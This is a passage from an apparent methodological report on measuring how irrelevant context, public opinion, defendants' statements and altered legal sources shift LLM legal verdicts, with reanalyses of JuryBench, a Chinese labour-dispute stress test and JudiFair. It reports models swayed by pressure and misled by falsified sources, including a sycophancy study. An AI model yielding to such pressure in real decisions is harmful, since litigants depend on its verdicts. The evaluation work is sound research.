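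To detect a net change of 5 points, the evaluator would need about 310 cases if 10% of verdicts flipped and about 940 if 30% did. Run-to-run variation therefore increases the number of cases needed by causing more flips. Taking the majority verdict of several runs usually reduces such flips.

The evaluator needs far fewer cases if both conditions use the same ones. With separate sets, detecting the fall from 80% to 75% would take nearly 1,100 cases in each condition. *Resolution Diagnostics* reports a median gain of 2.15 times from pairing across 40 pairs of models. The free program G*Power does the paired calculation, and *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains what to enter.

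### Excess disagreement

A signed test can miss a real effect if pressure moves some verdicts towards the worker and others towards the employer. The flip rate counts changes in both directions, but it also counts flips that would have occurred if the evaluator had submitted the same prompt twice. Excess disagreement subtracts those flips from the flip rate.

Suppose a model finds the employer liable with probability p in the neutral condition and q under pressure. One run from each condition will disagree with probability

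p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

Two neutral runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs under pressure with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the disagreement between conditions leaves

p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)².

This is the squared context shift for a verdict coded as 1 or 0, so excess disagreement corrects for run-to-run variation in the same way as the calculation for amounts of money. Excess disagreement is zero only when p and q are equal.

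To use it on the 200 cases, the evaluator has to run each version at least twice. Suppose repeated neutral runs disagree in 6% of cases and repeated runs under pressure in 8%. The average is 7%, so the excess disagreement is 19% − 7% = 12%.

If pressure completely reversed the verdict in some cases and left the rest alone, then 12% is the share of cases it reversed. Partial shifts count for less, so a case in which the probability of liability falls from 100% to 50% counts as only a quarter of a case. A shift of 35 percentage points in every case could also produce the 12%, but repeated runs would then disagree in more than 20% of cases on average. The actual rates of disagreement were 6% and 8%, so the probability must have shifted a lot in a minority of cases.

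### Why subtracting only the neutral rate fails

Repeating only the neutral version and subtracting its flip rate from the disagreement between conditions can misstate the effect of context. For a case with p = 0.5, the disagreement between conditions is 0.5 + q − q = 0.5, whatever q is. Two neutral runs also disagree half of the time, so the difference is always zero. If pressure turned an even case into certain liability, this method would find no effect, while the correct excess is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If pressure instead turned certain liability into an even case, the method would give 0.5, twice the correct value.

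The result can even be negative. If the probability of liability rises from 80% in neutral runs to 100% with added context, decisions differ between the two conditions in 20% of comparisons and between neutral runs in 32%. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives −12 percentage points, when the correct excess is +4.

An experiment outside law shows how much this can matter. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts under eight sets of instructions, and repeated every set. Repeating the default instructions changed 21.2% of the outcomes (win, tie or loss). Switching to instructions that, among other changes, told GPT-4.1 to give its verdict without reasons changed 41.6%, but repeating those new instructions changed only 5.6%. Subtracting only the default repeat rate from 41.6% gives an effect of 20.5 points,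 while subtracting only the new one gives 36.0. The correct method is to subtract the average of the two rates, which gives 28.2.

Yorke's experiment also shows why an evaluator shouldn't rely on the average score. When the instructions put accuracy first, the average score fell by only 0.49 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily have been chance. Yet 26.9% of outcomes changed, and the excess disagreement was 6.7 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.1). Yorke calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing prompts at random, keeping all the runs of each prompt together. The same method works for legal cases.

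With more than two possible outcomes, the subtraction is the same, but the excess equals half the sum of the squared changes in each outcome's probability. The excess doesn't measure how serious a change is. Under Yorke's verdict-only instructions, most changes were from a win to a tie, and only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. In a murder case, a court would want to know whether pressure changed the verdict to manslaughter or to an acquittal.

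The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a provider stores answers and reuses them for identical prompts, repeated runs will agree too often and the excess will look too large. If the provider updates the model between the neutral runs and the pressure runs, the update will look like an effect of context. Alternating the two conditions on the same day, with storage turned off, reduces both risks.

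### Noise rates taken from elsewhere

An evaluator should measure the flip rate separately for each model by repeating runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four models ten times at temperature 0 on general comparisons and found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. The rate also depends on the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% of verdicts on one benchmark, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. An evaluator who selects close cases should therefore expect a high flip rate and measure it on those cases.

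Rewording a prompt can change the flip rate between repeated runs, even when the meaning stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two models the same ten questions 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts, and the flip rate differed between the prompts by 13.4 percentage points on average. An emotive paragraph could plausibly change the rate as much, so the rate measured with a neutral prompt can't be assumed to hold when such a paragraph is added.

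In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the researchers had one language model play a user in conversation with another, then classified the result. When Claude Opus 4.6 played the user twice with identical settings, the verdicts agreed in 79.1% of 148 conversations. Changing the model that played the user lowered the agreement to about 73% on average. The researchers conclude that the change added only about 6 points of disagreement. Chance probably does play a large role, but they repeated the runs with only one of the eight user models. If the others were more consistent than Claude, the change added more than 6 points.

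A raw flip rate can also make noise look like a stable trait. Alloula and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of verdicts that change when they add an explanation, without subtracting the disagreement between identical runs. They found that the models that changed their verdicts most after relevant explanations also changed them most after irrelevant ones, and they suggest that each model has an inherent level of sensitivity. Run-to-run variation could produce part of this pattern, because an inconsistent model flips often whatever the evaluator adds. Alloula and colleagues ran each model with five random seeds, so they may already have the data to check this.

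Using a baseline rate borrowed from elsewhere is riskier when the sample is small. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on vignettes based on data from COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. When the framing changed from recidivism to rehabilitation, the model's decision changed in 16.0% of 50 pairs, with an interval from 8.3% to 28.5%. This would be strong evidence of an effect if decisions flipped in 2% of pairs of identical prompts, but if they flipped in 10%, chance could explain the result.

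Evaluators also need a rule for answers they can't read. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether models changed their safety verdicts when researchers reworded the policy. It calculates Gemini's results both with unreadable answers counted as flips and with them left out. Leaving them out gives an excess of 6.5% on clear cases, which is still statistically significant. Reporting both versions shows whether the conclusion depends on how unreadable answers are handled.

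### Defendants' statements in JuryBench

JuryBench, a benchmark from September 2026, tests whether a defendant's statement changes the verdicts of simulated jurors. Cho-Ying Wu of Bosch AI Research built it for *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 controversial US criminal cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each case has two versions, one with a defendant who fits a common stereotype and one with a defendant who contradicts it. Twenty models each played 12 jurors with different political views and decided every version with and without a statement of about 15 sentences. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, but this design should produce 480,000.

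A legal expert gave each possible verdict a severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15. Wu defines the statement effect as

statement effect = severity without the statement − severity with the statement.

A positive effect means a milder verdict, so the sign is the reverse of the context shift's. The "success rate" is the share of comparisons in which the verdict became milder, the "hurt rate" is the share in which it became harsher, and the rest are unchanged. Results for six of the models are:

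| Model | Mean statement effect | Milder | Harsher | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.05 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.06 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

For 15 of the 20 models, statements made verdicts harsher on average. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt.

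GPT-5.4's mean effect is close to zero, but about one verdict in six changed. The published rates don't give the typical size of these changes. If the verdicts that became milder fell by 5 points on average, those that became harsher must have risen by about 5.4 to produce the published mean. The mean absolute change would then be about 0.9 points, about 15 times the size of the mean effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts became milder slightly more often than harsher, yet its mean effect is slightly towards harshness, so its harsher changes must have been larger on average.

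It is unclear how many of GPT-5.4's verdict changes were due to the statements. Wu set the temperature to 0.2 where possible, which leaves some randomness, and reports no repeated runs of identical prompts. If repeating a prompt changed about 17% of verdicts, run-to-run variation alone would explain GPT-5.4's flip rate, whereas if it changed 2%, most of the changes would be due to the difference between the two prompts. Running each version twice would measure this variation.

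Chance is much less likely to explain the large mean effects, because random changes cancel out over thousands of comparisons. With 12,000 comparisons per model, the effect for Gemini 3 Flash works out to about 1,800 milder verdicts and 640 harsher ones, a difference far too large to be run-to-run variation. For GPT-5.4, it works out to about 990 milder and 1,060 harsher, a difference chance could easily produce.

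Wu's regression is further evidence of real effects that cancel out. Wu multiplied a score for each juror's politics by a score for whether the defendant's background would appeal to liberals or conservatives. For most models, a statement helped the defendant more when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. GPT-5.5 showed one of the strongest patterns, although its mean effect is small and its milder and harsher verdicts are almost equally common. Random variation should not depend on whether the background suits the juror, so at least some of GPT-5.5's changes were probably systematic.

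Wu also asked 12 US lay people to decide 25 of the cases, first without the statement and then with it. Their verdicts became milder in 13.3% of comparisons, became harsher in 16.5% and stayed the same in 70.2%. The last figure is an imperfect benchmark for the models, because the participants could remember their first answers and always saw the version with the statement second.

Even with repeated runs, JuryBench would measure other effects along with context sensitivity. When a statement is present, the prompt instructs the model to "especially consider" it and mentions that it may affect credibility and remorse. Wu removed these instructions from the version without a statement, so the two versions differ in both the statement and the instructions. The statements can also raise self-defence or duress, which a juror may lawfully consider. To isolate the emotional appeal, an evaluator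 could keep the instructions the same and compare each statement with a flatly worded one that raises the same defence.

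## Rechecking the stress test on Chinese labour disputes

Xie and colleagues measured baseline error and the effect of public opinion in the same labour disputes, so their experiment is a good test of whether published measures separate the two. In the abstract of their March 2026 paper, they conclude that public opinion "substantially amplifies" the models' deviations from real rulings. Their tables show that awards usually rose in the public-opinion condition. But one of their measures mixes this rise with the baseline error, another is almost meaningless as an average, and the two prompts may have differed in more than public opinion.

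### The disputes, the comments and the prompts

Xie and colleagues took 10,000 judgments dated 2019 to 2021 from China Judgments Online, the courts' public database. The disputes concerned employers who had allegedly paid less than the contract wage, less than the minimum wage, or too little for overtime. The researchers removed the judge's reasoning and decision from each judgment, along with names, regions and genders. A language model, ChatGLM-4, extracted the payments the court had ordered, and a script added them up to give the reference judgment.

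Both steps could affect the baseline error. Chinese provinces set their own minimum wages, so a model may be unable to determine the minimum without the region. And if ChatGLM-4 missed a payment, the reference would be too low and every tested model would look too generous. The researchers report that their three annotators agreed well on the workers' occupations (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.829, where 1 is perfect agreement), but report no such check on the amounts. Court awards also have the general weaknesses as a reference described in an earlier section.

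The public opinion came from comments on 386 videos on Douyin, a Chinese short-video platform. The researchers collected 319,448 comments and kept 309,642 after discarding those that contained only punctuation, emojis or usernames. They trained a classifier to separate negative comments from the rest, with 92% accuracy, and sorted the 146,537 relevant comments into five topics. Of these comments, 78% are negative, ranging from 74% for those about employers to 86% for those about legal relations at work.

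The models received topics without the text of the comments, along with four indicators for each topic: the number of comments, the share that were negative, the level of user engagement and the average number of replies. The experiment therefore tests how models respond to a statistical report of public opinion, not to angry language. It is also unclear which side public opinion favoured, because the classifier did not record whom a comment attacked. A comment mocking workers for complaining would count as negative, and so would one insulting an employer.

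In the neutral condition, each model played a judge who decides strictly by labour law, regardless of public sentiment. It assessed the facts and listed the amounts the employer owed, excluding interest. The researchers added these up themselves because language models make arithmetic mistakes.

The stress test covered five models from 2024: farui-plus (a legal model from Alibaba), ChatGLM-4-9b, DeepSeek V2.5, Google's gemma-2-9b and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Three of them have only 7 or 9 billion parameters, which is small even for 2024. The results are weak evidence about the models a court might use in 2026.

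### Baseline error and context shift for each model

Here R is the court's award, and N and P are the model's awards without and with public opinion. The four published measures are:

- Compensation Change Rate before public opinion: CCR-before = (N − R) / |R|
- Compensation Change Rate after public opinion: CCR-after = (P − R) / |R|
- Opinion-Influenced Compensation Deviation Ratio: OICDR = (P − R) / |N − R|
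- Compensation Inflation Multiple: CIM = P / |R|

CCR-before is the baseline error as a fraction of the court's award. CCR-after minus CCR-before is (P − N) / |R|, the context shift on the same scale. The published tables don't list this difference. The last column below divides the shift by the average neutral award to show the percentage by which the model raised its own awards.

| Model | CCR-before | CCR-after | Context shift | CIM | Rise over neutral award |
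|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 0.851 | 2.874 | +2.023 | 3.873 | 109% |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.818 | 1.649 | +0.831 | 2.648 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.518 | 0.784 | +0.266 | 1.784 | 18% |
| ChatGLM-4-9b | 1.263 | 1.460 | +0.197 | 2.460 | 9% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 0.396 | 0.476 | +0.080 | 1.476 | 6% |

ChatGLM had the largest baseline error. With no public opinion in the prompt, it awarded on average 126% more than the court, and public opinion added only another 20 percentage points. Farui-plus had a smaller baseline error, at 85% too high, but its awards shifted by 202 points when public opinion was included. DeepSeek had the smallest baseline error and the smallest shift.

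Xie and colleagues describe CIM as the multiplicative change in compensation due to public opinion. But the formula doesn't contain the neutral award, so it can't measure a change. For any positive court award, CIM equals CCR-after plus 1, and the table's values match this apart from rounding. A model that awards twice the court's amount in both conditions has a CIM of 2, even though public opinion has no effect on it. By CIM, ChatGLM (2.460) and gemma (2.648) look about equally inflated, but most of ChatGLM's excess was already there in the neutral condition, while gemma raised its awards by nearly half when public opinion was added.

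A smaller problem with CCR is that it keeps its sign, although Xie and colleagues interpret a higher value as a greater discrepancy. DeepSeek's CCR-before of −0.07 for clerical workers therefore doesn't show that its awards were accurate.

### Why the largest numbers mean the least

OICDR divides a model's error under public opinion by its baseline error. Xie and colleagues treat any value above 1 as a sign that public opinion made the error worse. If the court awarded 50,000 yuan, a model whose award rises from 50,010 to 55,010 yuan under public opinion scores 501, and one whose award rises from 80,000 to 85,000 scores 1.17. Both awards rose by 5,000 yuan, but the first model scores over 400 times higher because its baseline error was 10 yuan and the second's was 30,000.

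OICDR is undefined when the neutral award exactly matches the court's, because the formula then divides by zero. In a note under the formula, the researchers recommend a different method for cases where the court awarded nothing, but those cases are a problem for CCR and CIM, which divide by the court's award. The researchers don't explain how they handled disputes in which the model had matched the court.

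The sign of the OICDR causes another problem. If the correct award is 50,000 yuan and a model's award falls from 40,000 to 20,000, its error triples, but its OICDR is −3, which is below 1. A model unaffected by public opinion scores 1 when its neutral award is too high and −1 when it is too low. If it errs equally often in each direction, its average is 0, so 1 is the wrong threshold.

Averaging OICDR over many disputes doesn't help. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* notes that errors divided by the errors of a comparison forecast have an undefined mean and infinite variance. Suppose the size of a model's neutral error is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10,000 yuan, and its award under public opinion is always 5,000 yuan too high. Neutral errors between 1,000 and 10,000 yuan contribute 1.15 to the average OICDR. Errors between 100 and 1,000 yuan contribute another 1.15,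 and so do errors between 10 and 100, because each group is ten times rarer than the one before but has OICDRs ten times as high. If errors can be arbitrarily small, the total grows without limit.

In a real sample, the average therefore depends mostly on a few disputes in which the model's neutral award happened to be very close to the court's. The highest OICDR in the tables is 2,488, for farui-plus in managers' disputes. In a sample of 500 such disputes, a single one could produce this average if the model's neutral award differed from the court's by 0.01 yuan and its award under public opinion was 12,440 yuan too high. The published tables don't give the number of disputes in each occupation.

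Run-to-run variation alone can also produce a high OICDR. Suppose the court awarded 50,000 yuan, and a model that ignores public opinion awards 50,010 half of the time and 52,000 the other half. If the first run gives the lower award and the second gives the higher, OICDR is 2,000 / 10 = 200. In the reverse order, it is 10 / 2,000 = 0.005. When the two runs differ, the average is about 100, which looks as if public opinion made the error a hundred times larger.

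The results for individual occupations show how little OICDR has to do with the context shift:

| Model and occupation | CCR-before | CCR-after | Context shift | OICDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| farui-plus, elementary occupations | 0.37 | 15.68 | +15.31 | 39 |
| ChatGLM, managers | 1.35 | 1.38 | +0.03 | 1,647 |
| DeepSeek, technicians | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 90 |
| DeepSeek, elementary occupations | 0.72 | 0.43 | −0.29 | 253 |
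| farui-plus, service and sales workers | 4.16 | 0.66 | −3.50 | 582 |

Elementary occupations are unskilled jobs such as cleaning and labouring. The largest shift in the experiment has the lowest OICDR of these five. In the last two rows, the average award moved towards the court's, yet OICDR is in the hundreds. Xie and colleagues cite DeepSeek's OICDR of 253 as evidence of vulnerability, although its awards went from an average of 72% above the court's to 43% above.

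These two rows contradict the claim that public opinion consistently amplified deviation, but they don't prove that public opinion made the models more accurate. An average can fall because overpayments shrank, underpayments grew, or one absurd award appeared only in the neutral run.

### A few extreme awards

Each model's overall figures are unweighted averages of its results for nine occupations, so an occupation with 50 disputes counts as much as one with 3,000, and one extreme result can dominate. Leaving out elementary occupations lowers farui-plus's shift from 2.02 to 0.36, well below gemma's 0.89.

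That comparison is a little unfair to gemma, because it removes farui-plus's most extreme rise but keeps its most extreme fall. If service and sales workers are also excluded, the two models are nearly equal, at 0.91 for farui-plus and 0.95 for gemma. Using the median occupation instead of the mean puts farui-plus first again, at 0.85 against gemma's 0.44, so it is uncertain which is more sensitive. The other three models rank in the same order by mean and median, with Qwen first, then ChatGLM, then DeepSeek.

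Xie and colleagues interpret farui-plus's result for elementary occupations as a more than 40-fold amplification and a serious risk for vulnerable workers. The result could also come from a mistake in reading the model's answers. Chinese amounts often use the unit 万, which means ten thousand. If a script read one correct award as ten thousand times too high, the average for a group of about 650 disputes would rise by 15. A very small court award could also raise the average sharply. If the court awarded 10 yuan and the model awarded 50,000, the CCR would be 4,999. The researchers report no rule for finding or handling such cases.

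The results by topic partly support this explanation. Farui-plus's CIM is between 1.8 and 2.0 for three of the five topics, but 4.2 for workers' income and 7.3 for worker identity. None of the other four models gave its highest awards for worker identity, and ChatGLM and Qwen gave their lowest awards there. A general weakness on that topic would probably have appeared in more than one model, whereas a few extreme awards could occur in any topic.

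### No clear pattern by occupation or topic

Extreme values also affect the conclusion that models are less reliable in disputes involving low-skilled workers. Xie and colleagues name three such groups: elementary occupations, service and sales workers, and machine operators and assemblers. The next table compares the five models' mean shift with their median shift, which a single model can't distort.

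| Occupation | Median CCR-before | Median shift | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Technicians | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Elementary occupations | 0.72 | 0.36 | 3.21 |
| Service and sales workers | 0.72 | 0.14 | −0.53 |
| Professionals | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Craft workers | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Clerical workers | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
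| Skilled agricultural workers | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The median baseline error is highest for managers and technicians, and the median shift is largest for clerical workers and professionals. Service and sales workers have the second smallest median shift. These results don't support the claim about low-skilled workers, whose mean shift is high only because of farui-plus's shift for elementary occupations. They also aren't good evidence that professionals are at greater risk, because the differences are small and the tables contain no measure of uncertainty.

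The claim about topics is no stronger. Xie and colleagues write that opinion about worker identity, job-seeking and legal relations at work consistently caused disproportionate deviations. Yet job-seeking produced the lowest average awards of the five topics for both DeepSeek and gemma. OICDR is again misleading. Qwen's awards hardly varied by topic, with a CIM between 1.62 and 1.73, but its OICDR ranged from 119 to 1,259.

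The small differences between topics raise a doubt about the whole experiment. If the models were responding to public opinion, one might expect a topic with 86% negative comments to have more effect than one with 74%. DeepSeek's awards were instead slightly higher for the 74% topic (a CIM of 1.46 against 1.42). A range of 12 percentage points is too narrow for a strong test, but the pattern would also fit a model that reacts to the new form of the prompt and is little affected by the opinions in it.

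### What changed between the two prompts

Xie and colleagues write that the opinion indicators "replaced the original judicial context in the LLM prompt". This wording is ambiguous, but it may mean that the two prompts differ in more than the indicators.

The stress test probably did not remove the facts of the case. That would be the most damaging possibility, because the models would have had to guess. ChatGLM's average error varies greatly between occupations, from 0.36 for agricultural workers to 2.43 for technicians, and the occupations come in nearly the same order in both conditions. It is hard to see how the model could have reproduced this order without the facts.

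The indicators may instead have replaced the instruction to decide strictly by labour law, independently of public sentiment. The measured shift would then combine the effect of adding the indicators with the effect of dropping that instruction, much as JuryBench changed its instructions together with the defendant's statement. If the new prompt also told the model to take public opinion into account, a higher award could show that the model followed that instruction. The "judicial context" that the indicators replaced might also have included statutes, which would have left the models with less law to work with.

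The paper does not include either prompt. Xie and colleagues refer readers to their public code repository, JudicialAIsafety, for both. Anyone citing the results as evidence of context sensitivity should first compare the two prompts word by word.

Even if the instructions turn out to be identical, the experiment has no placebo text. This matters more than usual because the indicators are numbers, and a model might move its answer towards a number simply because it is in the prompt, whatever the number counts. The topics contain between 5,438 and 60,510 comments, and a model could easily mistake figures of that size for sums of money in a wage dispute.

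The researchers also report no repeated runs, although they cite Blair-Stanek and Van Durme on unstable answers. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the change in the result for a single dispute is due to chance.

### Conclusions that hold up

Chance can't explain the general rise in awards. The average award rose in 42 of the 45 combinations of model and occupation, fell in two and stayed the same in one. If the two conditions differed only by run-to-run variation, rises and falls would be about equally common. Something in the second prompt led all five models to award more, though it may not have been public opinion.

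In the neutral baseline condition, the models' average awards were above the courts' in 44 of the 45 combinations. Xie and colleagues note that workers most often win only part of what they claim, so models that tend to grant the whole claim would produce this result. But the models didn't necessarily overpay in most disputes, because a minority of large overpayments could raise their average above the courts'.

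The ranking of models by shift partly holds up, since farui-plus and gemma clearly shifted more than ChatGLM and DeepSeek. The OICDR values and the conclusions about low-skilled workers and emotional topics should not be cited as findings.

### How to reanalyse the data

Someone with the court award and both model awards for each dispute could repair much of the analysis without rerunning a model. The first step is to check the extreme values by hand, such as every model award more than ten times the court's, and to compare a random sample of the extracted court awards with the original judgments. Disputes in which the court awarded nothing need separate treatment.

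The context shift should then be calculated from the model's two awards alone, as P − N in yuan and as the logarithm of P / N. The published shift is still divided by the court's award, so a rise of 5,000 yuan counts as 0.1 when the court awarded 50,000 and as 10 when it awarded 500. The logarithm avoids this and isn't affected by mistakes in extracting the court's award. Reporting the median and the share of large shifts, with every dispute weighted equally, would keep a few awards from determining the result.

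Whether public opinion made the errors larger is a separate question. The simplest way to answer it is to count the disputes in which P is further from the court's award, R, than N is. To measure how much the errors changed, an established alternative to OICDR is the geometric mean of the relative absolute errors. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recommended it for calibrating a model on a set of series in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, which compared error measures on 191 economic time series. For the labour disputes, this would mean calculating |P − R| / |N − R| for each dispute, averaging the logarithms of these ratios and exponentiating the average.

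In the example with awards of 50,010 and 52,000 yuan, the two possible ratios are 200 and 0.005. Their ordinary mean is about 100, but their geometric mean is exactly 1, which correctly indicates no effect. The geometric mean still fails if either award matches the court's exactly, so the analyst would have to set a minimum error in advance, such as 1% of the court's award. The geometric mean also can't replace the context shift, because a model that goes from 10,000 yuan too high to 10,000 too low scores 1 although its award has moved by 20,000.

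The existing data may put an upper limit on run-to-run variation. The results by topic suggest that the researchers ran each dispute separately under all five topics. If they did, the differences between the five awards for each dispute include both chance variation and any real effect of the topic, so chance variation alone can't be larger.

Only a new experiment can show whether public opinion caused the rise. It could use 500 of the disputes in four versions with identical instructions: the neutral version, a placebo with the same four numbers describing cooking videos, a report that 80% of commenters support the worker, and a report that 80% support the employer. Five runs of each would take 10,000 calls per model, as many as a single pass through the original judgments. Public opinion would be the best explanation only if awards followed the side the commenters supported and the placebo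 had little effect.

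## Whether more accurate models are also steadier

The experiments described so far give mixed evidence on whether the most accurate model in the neutral condition is also the one whose decisions change least when irrelevant material is added. If it were, an evaluator could run the neutral test alone. GPT-5 applied the right state's law in every version of the car accident case, whichever party was sympathetic. In the Chinese labour disputes, however, ChatGLM had the largest baseline error of the five models but the second smallest percentage rise in its awards.

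Whether more accurate models are steadier may also depend on what the evaluator adds to the case. Online anger is a form of pressure, while a defendant's gender is irrelevant and may exert no pressure at all. A regulation with a false date is misleading law, which a judge would be right to follow if it were genuine. A well-drafted brief is legitimate argument, and a judge is supposed to respond to it. A model's decisions could change in response to one of these but not another.

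The labour study is the only one described here that measured both baseline error and the shift caused by public pressure, and its five models date from 2024. Other studies cover the other kinds of added context. The newest one here, *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026), gave models false legal sources.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Measure of accuracy | Newest models |
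|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Irrelevant attributes | Distance from the real sentence | Mostly small and mid-sized models from 2025 or earlier |
| Molfetta and colleagues | Legal sources, genuine or false | Multiple-choice score | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B |
| Suttle and Lillis | Quality and order of arguments | None | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Bessis and colleagues | Order of evidence | None | GPT-5.2 |
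| *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* | Irrelevant attributes | None | ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash |

None of them includes the leading models of October 2026, and only the first two can compare accuracy with steadiness directly.

### Irrelevant attributes in 1,100 criminal cases

Hu and colleagues built a dataset called JudiFair from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They defined 65 labels with 161 possible values, and writing each judgment with each value gives 177,100 versions. The labels include the defendant's gender and household registration, the judge's age, the level of the court, and whether the trial was open to the public or broadcast online. The researchers left out crimes for which a label could matter legally, such as bribery when they varied the defendant's occupation. They then asked 16 models for a sentence and calculated three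 measures:

- *inconsistency*, the share of judgments in which the model's answer changes when the label changes
- *bias*, which they assess by counting the label values that move sentences significantly in one direction
- *imbalanced inaccuracy*, which is present if the size of the model's error differs between groups, such as men and women.

Inconsistency is a raw flip rate, so it includes run-to-run variation. It averaged more than 15% at temperature 0. Of the 15 models tested at that temperature, 14 had more biased labels than chance would explain, and 14 showed significant imbalanced inaccuracy.

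None of the models was accurate in absolute terms. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, and the mean absolute percentage error was 219%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models were generally several times harsher than the courts. The percentage error doesn't distinguish sentences that were too long from those that were too short, but an average above 100% means that at least some were far too long. A minority of cases with very short real sentences could account for much of this average.

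The labels for open and broadcast trials come closest to public pressure. The researchers report that these two, like all the other factors that don't describe a person, had a significant effect in some models. This is weak evidence that an audience influences a model. If the tests were independent, a label with no effect on any of 15 models would still appear significant at the 10% level in at least one of them 79% of the time.

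A significant effect can also have an innocent explanation. Court level was among the labels with the most widespread effects, and higher courts usually handle more serious cases. A model that imposes a longer sentence in a higher court may be inferring that the crime was more serious, although the law doesn't justify a longer sentence when the facts are identical.

### Why accuracy and measured bias could rise together

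Hu and colleagues found that the number of biased labels rose with a model's accuracy and fell with its inconsistency. They suggest that when a model learns how courts sentence defendants, it also learns the courts' prejudices.

The choice of reference judgment makes this plausible. Suppose courts give men 24 months and women 20 months for the same offence. A model that gives everyone 22 months is wrong by two months in every case, while a model that copies the gap has no error. The direction of the models' biases also matches what earlier research found for human judges. When gender or rural household registration mattered, the models generally favoured women and punished rural defendants more. But some models also responded to sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments don't usually record, so they can't have learned every bias from judgments.

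Run-to-run variation could produce the same correlation without any difference in bias. Suppose two models both add 2% to the sentences of rural defendants. Across cases, the difference in sentence between the rural and urban versions of a case has a standard deviation of 20% for the first model and 50% for the second. With 1,100 cases, the standard errors of the average difference are 0.6% and 1.5%. A test at the 5% level would detect the bias about 91% of the time in the first model but only 26% in the second.

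JudiFair has 96 such comparisons, because one value of each label serves as the reference. If all 96 had a 2% bias, the first model would appear biased on about 88 label values and the second on about 25. The second model's extra variation would also move its sentences further from the real ones. The first model would therefore look more accurate, more consistent and more biased, although the two are equally biased.

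The results for temperature support this explanation. When Hu and colleagues raised the temperature of 12 models, inconsistency rose and the number of biased labels fell. They suggest that randomness may mask bias. Extra randomness makes unfairness harder to detect without making a model fairer to any group of defendants.

A different measure could reverse the correlation. Averaging the absolute change in sentence, without correcting for chance, would have made the second model look less accurate and more biased. The fairest comparison would average the squared effect of each label after subtracting its squared standard error, as with the context shift.

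The sample of 15 models is also small. A correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.85, and that assumes the models are independent, which models from the same developer are not. Hu and colleagues found no significant benefit from newer release dates or larger size, and larger models may have been more inconsistent.

### Knowing the law and resisting false sources

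Molfetta and colleagues wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU laws affect one another, such as whether one regulation repeals another. Seven models answered them without sources, with the genuine documents, and with documents that another language model had altered. That model changed dates, exceptions or the relationship between two laws in ways meant to lead the reader to a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed the seven models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

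| Model | Correct without sources | With genuine sources | With altered sources | Share of score lost to altered sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 59% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 79% |
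| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 80% |

The last column compares scores with altered sources to scores with no sources. The three models that scored highest without sources lost the largest share of their score. With altered sources, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the altered text must have led them towards particular wrong answers. The correlation between the first and third columns of scores is about −0.6, but with seven models this could be chance.

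Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models resist false authority less well. But the models also differ in training, and neither pair of models from the same family shows this pattern. GPT-OSS scored 13.7% with 20 billion parameters and 13.4% with 120 billion, while the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one. The researchers also suggest that models trained to reason at length find ways to justify the text in front of them, which may be a better explanation.

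One of their summary measures exaggerates the pattern. The Parametric Override Index is supposed to be higher when a model holds on to what it knows. With A for accuracy without sources and M for accuracy with misleading ones,

index = 1 − (A − M) / (1 − M) = (1 − A) / (1 − M).

The index is therefore the error rate without sources divided by the error rate with misleading ones. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% scores 0.50, while one whose accuracy falls from 50% to 10% scores 0.56, which counts as better. For the same drop in accuracy, a model that is more accurate without sources gets a worse score, so the raw scores are better evidence.

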